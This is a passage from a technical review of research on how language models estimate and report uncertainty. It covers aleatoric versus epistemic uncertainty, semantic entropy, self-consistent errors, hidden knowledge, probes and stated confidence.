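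Yadkori and colleagues (2024) built a method on chained queries in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*. The model's own samples serve as the earlier answers, so the method needs no answer key or further training. It assumes that good answers are independent of one another once the question is fixed, as tosses of a known coin are. It also assumes that an answer placed in the prompt, even a wrong one, won't sway a model that knows the subject. Tomov and colleagues doubt that real models behave this way, and cite research on what happens when a prompt conflicts with a model's knowledge. A model may repeat "Elsa" just because the word appears in the prompt, or switch to "Anna" because "Elsa" has already been given. Either habit would make the two answers depend on each other even when the model knows the subject. In their tests, the method scored 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA∗, about the same as semantic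 entropy. They used ten samples and their own prompt, so a different implementation might do better.

Ahdritz and colleagues found that a network can learn, at least in a toy task, to follow a hint only when the question has a fixed answer. They trained a model of about 100 million parameters on questions whose first bit indicated their type. For one type, the answer was a random bit fixed at the start, which the model could in principle memorise. For the other, the answer was a fresh random bit each time. When the prompt contained an earlier answer, the model moved towards it on questions with fixed answers, whether or not it was right, but kept its 50–50 prediction on the others.

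Results on ordinary text were weaker. Ahdritz and colleagues took words where LLaMA 7B was uncertain about what came next, showed it a copy of the text with one of its own candidate words filled in, and measured how far its uncertainty fell. They then tested how well this drop predicted whether a much larger model was confident about the same word. The AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.71, against 0.52 to 0.56 for LLaMA 7B's original uncertainty. The prompt had to include a marker that separates documents, so that the hint looked like independent evidence. Without any marker, the AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.56 in one comparison. On Pythia, another family of models, the test did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54. How well chained queries work therefore depends on how a particular model uses its prompt.

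### Training a model on pairs of answers

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) collect two independent answers to each question, for instance from two experts. They train a model to predict the first answer from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer. The title refers to cheating in an exam, where a student who knows the subject gains nothing by looking at a neighbour's paper. Similarly, the amount a model's prediction improves when it is given the first answer shows how much it doesn't know.

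To measure the gain for an answer y, they compute

variance = P(y) × [P(y, after seeing y) − P(y)].

For the coin with an unknown 80% bias, the variance of the probability of heads is 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.09. Its square root is 0.3, the distance from the predicted 50% to the true 80% or 20%. The variance is zero for the fair coin and 0.25 for the coin with two identical sides, which corresponds to a distance of 0.5.

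Ordinary calibration can't distinguish these coins, because a prediction of 50% is calibrated for all of them. Johnson and colleagues define a stronger requirement, *second-order calibration*, under which a model must give both the right average probability and the right variance around it across questions it can't tell apart. They prove that a model meets this requirement if and only if its predictions of pairs are calibrated in the ordinary sense. The usual training loss, applied to pairs, therefore favours second-order calibration for the same reason that it favours ordinary calibration.

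A second score helps with long answers. It divides the probability of an answer by its probability after the model has seen it:

confidence = P(y) / P(y, after seeing y).

To test it, the researchers trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number" or "It is spelled S I X". Early digits appeared often in the training data and later ones rarely. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, "That's an even number" had a raw probability of about 2.5%, and a sentence spelling out "seven" had about 0.2%. These figures are low partly because the model could have made many other statements about the digit. The confidence scores were 0.53 and 0.09, close to the one-in-two chance that a digit is even and the one-in-ten chance that it is seven. Dividing by the second probability removed the uncertainty about wording but left the uncertainty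 about the digit.

If a model is calibrated on pairs, the share of its answers that are impossible under the true distribution is at most one minus its average confidence. The π model mostly stayed within this limit. For some malformed sentences, however, its confidence score was above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and occasionally around 10,000.

The method also worked on pictures that people label differently. The researchers used a set with more than 50 human labels per image and made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each picture. Their best pair-trained network predicted probabilities with an average squared error of 0.150 and estimated that error at 0.153. Eight ordinary networks had an error of 0.148, but the disagreement between them, a standard estimate of epistemic uncertainty, was only 0.014 because they had all made similar mistakes.

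The main obstacle is that a language model's training text seldom contains two independent answers to the same question, and two websites that copy from each other don't count as independent. Johnson and colleagues propose collecting such pairs of answers for fine-tuning, but their largest network had 85 million parameters, so the method remains untested on models of the size people use.

### Clarifying the question first

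Some questions have several good answers because they are unclear. For example, the answer to "Where does the new Fallout game take place?" depends on which game is meant. If a model first specifies the game, much of the spread in its answers may disappear.

In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the confidence of PaLM, a Google language model, by drawing ten samples at a temperature of 0.5 and calculating the share that matched the model's answer at temperature 0. Their prompts contained six solved examples, three of which restated an ambiguous question more precisely before answering it. They counted an answer as right if it fitted any accepted reading of the question.

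On unambiguous questions, this agreement score had an AUROC of 0.830, about the same as the 0.843 for the probability of the answer string. On AmbigQA, where raters had marked about half the questions as ambiguous, the AUROC was 0.821 for agreement but fell to 0.731 for string probability. Part of that fall may come from the restated questions, which add text and so lower the string's probability.

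This is consistent with Tomov and colleagues' findings because the two groups used the spread for different purposes. Cole and colleagues wanted to know whether a user should accept an answer, and agreement was a good guide to that. But their score doesn't show why agreement is low, which a system would need to know to choose between asking the user what they meant and looking up a fact.

PaLM was poor at recognising ambiguous questions. The best method was 58% accurate, while labelling every question ambiguous would have been 53% accurate. Cole and colleagues suggest that nearly all questions are somewhat ambiguous. For example, someone who asks "Where is the World Cup going to be?" usually wants to know the country, but a fan who lives in the host country may want to know the cities.

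Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turn clarification into a measurement. They generate several clarifications of a question, add each one to the prompt in turn and collect the answers. The entropy of the pooled answers then divides into two parts:

total entropy = mutual information between answer and clarification + average entropy after clarification.

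Suppose a model is asked "Who is the president of this country?", where the country is equally likely to be the United States or France. The model always gives the same name for the United States but splits evenly between two names for France. In the pooled answers, one name has 50% and the other two have 25% each, so the entropy is 1.040 nats. Once the country is specified, the entropy is zero for the United States and 0.693 for France, an average of 0.347. The question's ambiguity therefore accounts for 0.693 of the original 1.040 nats, and the model's uncertainty about France accounts for the other 0.347.

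When a clarification changes the model's answer, the mutual information between the two indicates that the question is ambiguous. Chained queries instead measure mutual information between successive answers, where it indicates that the model doesn't know the answer.

Hou and colleagues must assume that unclear wording is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they acknowledge that what remains after clarification differs from epistemic uncertainty as usually understood. The assumption fails for the fire triangle question, which is clear but doesn't determine which of the three components to name. No clarification could settle that without giving the answer, so the method would treat a spread over heat, fuel and oxygen as ignorance. The method also depends on good clarifications, since a model that misses one reading of a question will underestimate its ambiguity.

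### A larger model as the standard

The proof by Tomov and colleagues rules out any solution based only on the answer distribution, but the question contains more information. Someone who has never heard of Vänern can still see that "Vänern is the largest lake in" should be completed with one country, whereas "Vänern is" could continue in many ways. If a model's activations also reflect this difference, a probe could detect it.

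To get examples for training such a probe, Ahdritz and colleagues ran a small and a large model on the same passages and picked out places where the small one was unsure of the next word. They labelled this uncertainty epistemic if the large model was almost certain of the word, and aleatoric if the large model was about as unsure as the small one. The passages came from Wikipedia articles newer than the models' training text, because the large model might have memorised older ones.

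A linear probe on the activations of LLaMA 7B predicted whether the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA would be confident, with an AUROC of 0.93. The small model's entropy gave only 0.54, because the researchers had chosen words for which it was similar. They had also balanced the examples so that the preceding word did not help with the prediction. Without further training, the same probe scored 0.79 on computer code and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer sites, so it had not merely learned patterns specific to Wikipedia.

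These figures come from an easier task than a real application would involve, because the researchers left out words for which the large model's uncertainty was neither high nor low. When they put those words back, accuracy fell from above 85% to about 75%.

The probes that Tomov and colleagues trained did much worse, but they had a harder target and less data. They had to predict the size of the divergence, using at most 2,553 questions. Ahdritz and colleagues only had to predict whether the text had one likely continuation, and any passage could supply examples. The two results are compatible, because a network may represent that a question has a single answer without representing how far its own answer distribution is from the truth. Knowing that a question has only one right answer is already useful, because a wide spread then indicates ignorance.

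The accuracy of the labels depends on what the large model has learned. For an obscure person's birthday that neither model has learned, both would have high uncertainty, and the method would label it aleatoric even though the date is a fixed fact. A stronger large model would correct some of these labels. Ahdritz and colleagues also worked with single words and did not account for differences of wording, which semantic entropy was designed to remove.

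### Looking for ambiguity inside the network

A probe can also look for ambiguity directly, without a second model. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, paired ambiguous sentences with versions rewritten to have a single meaning. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction inside the network for each of four kinds of ambiguity, such as words with two meanings or sentences with two possible structures.

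They then *steered* the model by adding or subtracting these directions while it judged whether a sentence was ambiguous. Steering changed the judgements more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones, mainly in the lower-middle layers, but the effects were weak. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B when the current Dalai Lama was born. The unmodified model reported no ambiguity. After they added one of the directions, it replied that the phrasing could be slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title. Steering had produced this report even though the word "current" left hardly any ambiguity in the question.

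The researchers also used the directions in fine-tuning. Their method, DART, trains the model on questions with known answers and penalises changes to its activations that lie outside the ambiguity directions. The penalty is strongest on questions where the model already gives the right answer a high probability. On AmbigQA, with confidence taken from the probability of the answer string, the calibration errors for Llama-3.3-70B were:

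| Version of the model | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.543 |
| With steering | 0.458 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. The ambiguity directions lowered the error by a further 0.037, and random directions did not help, so the choice of directions seems to matter. But Nikas and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the directions represent ambiguity, because they made no comparison with directions for uncertainty or difficulty, which might work as well. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that the directions can separate a question with several good answers from one the model cannot answer.

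### Is the division itself clear?

These methods all try to sort uncertainty into two kinds, but they define those kinds differently. Hou and colleagues count an unclear question as aleatoric. Cole and colleagues give it its own category, *denotational uncertainty*, and leave aleatoric uncertainty out of their study. Ahdritz and colleagues in practice treat any uncertainty that remains in the larger model as aleatoric, so uncertainty about the same birthday could change category when someone trains a better model.

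Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the division of uncertainty into these two kinds is itself unclear. The standard formula for ensembles measures epistemic uncertainty by how much several models disagree. Tomov and colleagues cite the paper among criticisms that this formula mixes different sources of uncertainty. The formula can fail when models share an error and therefore agree, as the eight image networks did.

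Even a person can find it hard to tell whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Cole and colleagues give the example "Who won more games between the Packers and the Bears?", where the answer depends on the date. The uncertainty is aleatoric if we attribute it to the question leaving out the date, and epistemic if we attribute it to the model not knowing when the user is asking. The usual test is whether more knowledge would help, but it gives no clear answer here because either the user or the model could supply the date.

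Tomov and colleagues avoid part of the problem by defining both kinds of uncertainty against an explicit reference distribution. The definition is precise, but someone still has to choose the reference. A model that always answers "Elsa" has an error of 0.87 nats if the reference comes from Wikipedia's counts, but would have no error if the reference matched a person who always names the more famous sister.

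## What does the spread miss when a model is consistently wrong?

Semantic entropy is zero both for a model that correctly names Elsa in every sample and for one that wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia in every sample. Even a calibrated model makes some confident errors, but the spread becomes misleading when those errors are more common than the model's confidence implies or cluster in one kind of question.

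### Where consistent errors come from

Pretraining favours answers that match the text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose 90% of the passages that answer some question repeat a popular misconception and 10% give the true answer. A model that gives the misconception a probability of 90% and the true answer 10% has an average penalty of 0.325 nats, while a model that reverses those probabilities has a penalty of 2.083 nats. Training therefore pushes the model towards the false answer. Its 90% confidence is then calibrated to the text, even though its top answer to the question is always wrong.

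The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues allows for this because it assumes that each test set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining text. That assumption fails for questions chosen because people get them wrong, since the correct answers contradict much of what people write. Kalai and colleagues likewise derive their minimum error rate for training text without errors, and they expect real text, which contains half-truths, to cause more errors.

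A prompt can also mislead a model that would otherwise answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked plainly, but the Arctic fox when the prompt began by requesting truthful and meticulously accurate responses. Repeated sampling uses the same prompt each time, so any bias the prompt introduces affects every sample.

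In a long answer, a model may be misled by its own earlier text. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers by Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. An unsupported claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in the largest. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. The largest model made 1,448 of these later false claims and 650 first ones. Once an invented detail is in the text, further details that fit it probably become easy to predict. Checking each claim in a fresh conversation, as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies, at least prevents the model from seeing its earlier inventions.

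### Why semantic entropy fails on them

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error *self-consistent* if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same as the model's wrong answer at temperature 0. They built one test set in which every wrong answer was self-consistent and another, with the same number of wrong answers, in which the samples varied. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models (7 to 14 billion parameters) and two sets of questions.

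| Score | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer string | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy can have an AUROC below 0.5 when samples agree completely more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose the samples agree completely on every wrong answer and on 70 of 100 right answers, but vary on the other 30. No right answer then has lower entropy than a wrong one. The right and wrong answers tie in 70% of pairs, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.35.

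Tan and colleagues also counted errors in Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the larger models' errors, even though these models make fewer errors overall.

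The low temperature inflates the number of self-consistent errors. If a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 95% and the only alternative 5%, all 15 samples will agree 46% of the time at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but 96% of the time at temperature 0.5.

### When the samples vary but none is right

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got it wrong, with answers as high as 6 and 7.

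Suppose DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 six times and 3 four times. The spread would correctly signal doubt, but it would wrongly suggest that the answer is either 2 or 3. Ten trials are also too few to show how much probability the model gave the right answer, 1. Even at 26%, it would have a 5% chance of never producing 1 in ten attempts.

A model that spreads its guesses for an unknown birthday evenly over the year has an 87% chance of never giving the true date in fifty samples, but it is still calibrated. The DeepSeek example is worse because the answers concentrate on two wrong numbers. If a model did this on most letter-counting questions, its top answer might have a confidence of 60% and an accuracy near zero.

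The two errors also have different causes. Kalai and colleagues attribute miscounting letters to a poor model, not to a lack of pattern in the facts. A better model can learn to count letters, and the same model can get the count right by spelling the word out first. But no model can work out a stranger's birthday from their name by reasoning.

### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A confident error doesn't always mean that the model lacks the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, five at temperature 0.5 and one at 0. They then put each question into a longer prompt. One prompt imitated a child asking for help with a school project. Another described two students taking a hard test and contained deliberate spelling mistakes. With these prompts, the model answered some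 of the questions incorrectly.

The researchers measured confidence by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the runner-up, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the confident side of the threshold. Post-training made errors more confident. About a fifth of the errors by the base version of Mistral 7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 was no less confident in its errors with 27 billion parameters than with 9 billion.

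In *HACK*, published in October 2025, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues extended this design to more natural prompts and sorted errors by both knowledge and certainty:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model does not know the answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it answered the plain question correctly in all six attempts, and as not knowing it if it was wrong in all six. Only 3–5% of questions fell in between.

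They checked the sorting by steering the models. They averaged the activations for right answers and for wrong ones, then added the difference to the activations in 48 attention heads, components that carry information between tokens. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should mainly correct errors about facts the models already hold. It corrected 13–21% of the errors on known answers and 5–7% of those on unknown ones.

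The difference supports the sorting, but not conclusively. Steering corrected only about one in five errors on known answers. Those errors also arose because the researchers had changed the prompt, so steering may have worked better on them by cancelling the effect of the new wording. And six wrong attempts are weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, so the model may have known some of the supposedly unknown answers that steering corrected.

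Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known answers were high-certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. But these errors were rare as a share of all questions. The base version of Mistral 7B knew the answers to 31% of Natural Questions. With natural-sounding prompts, it got about 9% of those questions wrong, and 20% of those errors were high-certainty as measured by semantic entropy. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 6 high-certainty errors per 1,000 questions. By comparison, the model failed all six attempts on 64% of the questions.

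Neither study measured how often a model is certain about an answer it doesn't know. Popular misconceptions would usually be cases of this, so we can learn little from these figures about how common such misconceptions are.

### Right answers that sampling almost never finds

Conversely, a model may recognise a right answer but hardly ever produce it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied this *hidden knowledge* in *Inside-Out*, using about 1,700 questions on who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label released a recording. They asked post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each question 1,000 times at temperature 1, and added the reference answer to the samples if it was missing.

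They paired right and wrong answers to the same question and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a given score ranked the right answer higher. They compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with those from a linear probe on its activations. They trained the probe on other questions that the model could answer.

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 here is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%, and it never produced "Volvo Buses". Its output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of the eight pairs. The probability it gave to "True" when asked whether each answer was true did so in five pairs, and the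 probe did so in all eight.

Averaged over the models, the probe's score was 40% higher than the best score from the outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which required that no wording of the right answer had appeared and that the reference answer had a probability below 1%.

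An answer missing from 1,000 samples probably has less than a 0.3% chance of appearing in any one sample, so no practical number of repetitions would reveal it. The probe could rank it only because the researchers had supplied it, which makes the model's knowledge of the answer hard to use. At temperature 0, the model answered correctly 21.2% of the time. Taking the most common of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.0%, and letting the probe choose among them raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing reference answers to the candidates, the probe reached 32.0%.

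These are small models and deliberately obscure facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could usually supply the answer when shown the original passage up to that point. They counted it as *known* if the model usually gave the right answer to each of four questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse.

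The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26–34% of them. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11–12%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while recall failures became more common. In newer and larger models, missing knowledge has therefore declined much more than recall failures.

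A passage may contain clues to its missing word, so the test could overstate what a model has stored, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. The results also don't show how many of the recall failures repeated sampling would miss. A fact counts as unknown when at most half of eight answers to one of the questions are right, whether the answers vary or all are the same mistake.

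### Changing the question

Asking the plain question would have exposed every error that Simhi and colleagues induced with their prompts. In practice, nobody knows in advance which wording is reliable, but a system can try several and compare the answers.

Confident errors persist across prompts more than other errors do, but many change with the prompt. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues identified the questions a model got confidently wrong under each of two prompts, then divided the number in both groups by the number in at least one. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, this overlap averaged 13–27%, depending on the model, compared with 4–10% for random groups of errors of the same size. If the two groups are equally large, an overlap of 13–27% means that 23–42% of the confident errors under one prompt are also confident errors under the other. For the rest,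 the second prompt produced a right answer or a less certain error, and either could serve as a warning.

This works for errors caused by a prompt, but it should help much less with a misconception that the training text repeats in many forms, because every wording would lead to the same false answer. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording and more natural versions. But they compared performance over many questions, so changes on individual questions could have cancelled out.

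Reversing the question had a clearer effect. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed that order. A model may fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but correctly answer where Oasis played its first gig. A system could therefore test a proposed band by asking the model where that band first played and checking whether it names the Boardwalk.

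Reasoning before answering can also help a model recall facts that it misses when asked directly. In models designed to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. The models gave correct answers more consistently, so the gain did not come from trying a wider variety of answers. But Althoubi found that reasoning also makes the remaining wrong answers agree more often, so repeated sampling is less likely to reveal that they are wrong.

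### Asking another model

A second model helps if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. This count is strict because it excludes questions on which a model repeated the wrong answer in 14 of 15 samples.

They used this difference without generating any more answers. They gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a classifier on the second model's activations, and combined its score with that of a classifier on the first model. On self-consistent errors, the AUROC rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. For answers by Qwen2.5 7B to science questions, adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it from 0.825 to 0.879, and adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.845. The larger model's greater knowledge probably explains part of the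 benefit, but the smaller model's contribution suggests that a different perspective helps too.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports less encouraging results for multiple-choice questions. With three wrong options, two models that are both wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose at random, but they agreed substantially more often, especially when they came from the same developer or were more accurate. Tan and colleagues may have found so little overlap because open-ended questions allow many more wrong answers.

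Different models' forecasts can also be wrong in the same direction. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But the gap between models and humans suggests that agreement among three models is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources. If the models learned a misconception from the same websites, comparing them may only make the misconception look better supported.

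### Looking the answer up

Retrieval, which searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, can correct a misconception or supply a missing fact without relying on the model's memory. It still depends on finding the right document and reading it correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests of commercial legal research tools in the United States. The tools used retrieval, and some of their makers had advertised them as free of hallucinations, but they answered incorrectly 17–33% of the time.

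Running a search for every question takes time and money, so a developer might search only when the model's samples disagree. The developer would then check the unknown birthday and the letter count, but would skip every question on which the model repeats the same wrong answer.

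## What does a model report when asked how confident it is?

Asking a model once about its uncertainty would take less compute than repeated sampling, and a good reply could give the user more information than a percentage. For example, a model whose answers split 6–3–1 between Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne might reply that the capital is probably Canberra, possibly Sydney and, less likely, Melbourne. In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) tested whether 20 open models can write such a summary without first seeing their own samples.

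### Can a model describe its own answer distribution?

To score a summary, the researchers had to compare one piece of text with a whole distribution of answers. They used a fill-in-the-blank test:

1. Draw 50 answers from the model as a reference, and 50 more as test answers.
2. Hide one word of a test answer.
3. Have a second model, the judge, predict the hidden word after reading the summary.
4. Have the judge predict the same word after reading the 50 reference answers instead.
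5. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and average it over words, answers and questions.

A score of zero would mean that the summary was exactly as useful to the judge as the samples.

The paper illustrates this with the question of who was Australia's first prime minister. The judge has to complete a sentence about "Edmund _", elected in 1901. It gives "Barton" 70% and "Deakin" 28% after reading the summary, and 78% and 18% after reading the samples. The two predictions would match if about a tenth of the probability moved between words. A summary that mentioned only Barton would probably widen the gap, because it would give the judge little basis for assigning probability to "Deakin".

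Kirchhof and colleagues checked the score on pairs of summaries whose quality they knew. The better summary scored higher in 98.8% of pairs when the other contained altered facts, and in 93.2% when the other only left out some possibilities or details. A language model asked to rate the summaries did equally well on the altered facts, but it rated the better summary higher in only 47% of the pairs with omissions, which is no better than chance.

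They then tested the 20 models on 3,000 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table gives scores for six of the models, multiplied by 1,000, and lower scores are better.

| Model | Plain answer | Summary on request | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
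| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B, distilled) | 96 | – | 108 | 90 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 103 | – | 104 | 89 |

The plain answer is the model's reply at temperature 0, with no mention of alternatives. It is hard to beat because it is the ideal summary whenever all the samples agree. But most models' samples disagreed on a large share of the questions, where a description of the alternatives should have easily beaten it. Without seeing samples, only three models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, beat their plain answers by at least one point, and none gained more than two.

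Nineteen of the 20 models scored better when they summarised 20 of their own samples than when they answered plainly. The samples put the answer distribution into the prompt, so the task becomes ordinary summarising, which language models do well. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 72B scored 88 with this method, and people who summarised the same model's samples scored 90. However, the method requires the repeated sampling that asking a single question was meant to avoid.

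Summaries written without samples did list alternatives, but often not ones that the model would give. When Qwen2.5 72B reasoned before summarising, it named several possible answers on 85% of the questions where its samples disagreed and on 67% of those where they all agreed. Kirchhof and colleagues describe the summaries as nearly independent of the samples. The figures show a connection, but it is too weak for a user to rely on.

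Kirchhof and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 10,000 good summaries, which improved its performance on the training questions but not on new ones. This counts somewhat against the hypothesis that a base model can predict its own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues' adapters did predict base models' answers to new questions, but the questions were school mathematics and the adapters only had to produce an answer. Qwen3 8B had already been post-trained, and it had to write prose about trivia. It may have failed to predict its answers, or to turn a prediction into a description. Training one base model on both tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

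An unfaithful summary can still be useful. The summaries that Qwen2.5 72B wrote after reasoning contained the right answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for its plain answers. The SelfReflect score does not measure this benefit, because it compares the summary with the model's samples, not with the truth. It also does not penalize length, so a list of all 50 answers would probably score very well despite being unfriendly to users.

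### What a long chain of thought adds

Giving a single confidence figure is easier for a model than writing a full summary. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) studied how reasoning affects this figure in DeepSeek R1-32B, the distilled model in the table above. They used 270 questions, including 126 that needed only a fact and 134 that needed mathematics. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a fixed number of tokens. If the model finished early, they appended "Wait," and made it continue. The model then gave an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

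For comparison, they calculated semantic entropy from ten short answers given without reasoning, which together used about as many tokens as a 200-token chain of thought.

| Method | Average tokens | Accuracy, facts | AUROC, facts | Accuracy, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
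| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 218 | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

On the factual questions, reasoning barely changed how many the model got right, but it greatly improved how well the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The model gained usable information about its uncertainty without gaining the answers, which is the kind of separation the hypothesis predicts.

Podolak and Verma think the model cannot read its confidence directly and must first write out rival answers, much as repeated sampling does. To test this, they gave a second model, GPT-4o-mini, only the reasoning and had it estimate the probability of each final answer. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the entropy of GPT-4o-mini's estimates had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for DeepSeek's stated confidence.

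So the text of the reasoning contains enough information to judge the answer about as well as DeepSeek did. DeepSeek could also have used information beyond the text, because the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, and its stated confidence on factual questions was better than chance even without reasoning. These results come from one model and a small set of questions.

Kirchhof and colleagues found that reasoning made the same model's summaries less faithful, raising the score from 96 to 108. The two results are compatible because a useful confidence figure only has to be lower for doubtful answers than for safe ones, whereas a faithful summary has to include the right alternatives in the right proportions.

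### When does the network compute its confidence?

If Podolak and Verma were entirely right, a model that answers in a few words and then states its confidence would have little to base that confidence on. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the stated confidence inside Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained Google model, without letting it reason. They used mainly TriviaQA and asked the model for one of several confidence classes, such as "Almost certain".

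They compared two hypotheses. Under the *just-in-time* hypothesis, the network assesses its answer only when asked how confident it is. Under the *cached retrieval* hypothesis, it assesses the answer automatically as it finishes writing it, stores the result in its activations and retrieves it when asked.

The order of the prompt makes it possible to test whether the model begins assessing its answer before it is asked for its confidence or only afterwards. The question and the model's answer come first, followed by a newline, the instructions for rating confidence and a final colon, after which the model states its confidence. A language model's activations at any position depend only on the text up to that position, so at the newline after the answer, the network has not yet processed the request. If changing the activations there changes the stated confidence in a systematic way, the network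 must have begun assessing its answer before the request.

The researchers first steered one position in one layer at a time, along the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Steering at the newline raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the newline had no effect, so not just any disturbance near the answer changes the stated confidence.

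The researchers next used *patching*, which tests whether a position holds enough information to restore confidence that the network has lost. They replaced the activations of the answer tokens with averages from 100 other trials. The network could no longer assess its answer, and its stated confidence fell to the lowest class. They then put back the original activations at a single position. Restoring the newline recovered part of the confidence and worked best at layer 25. Restoring the colon recovered nearly all of it, but only after layer 30.

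*Noising* instead tests whether a position is needed for the stated confidence. The researchers left the answer intact and replaced the activations at one position with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. Doing this at either the newline or the colon partly disrupted the stated confidence.

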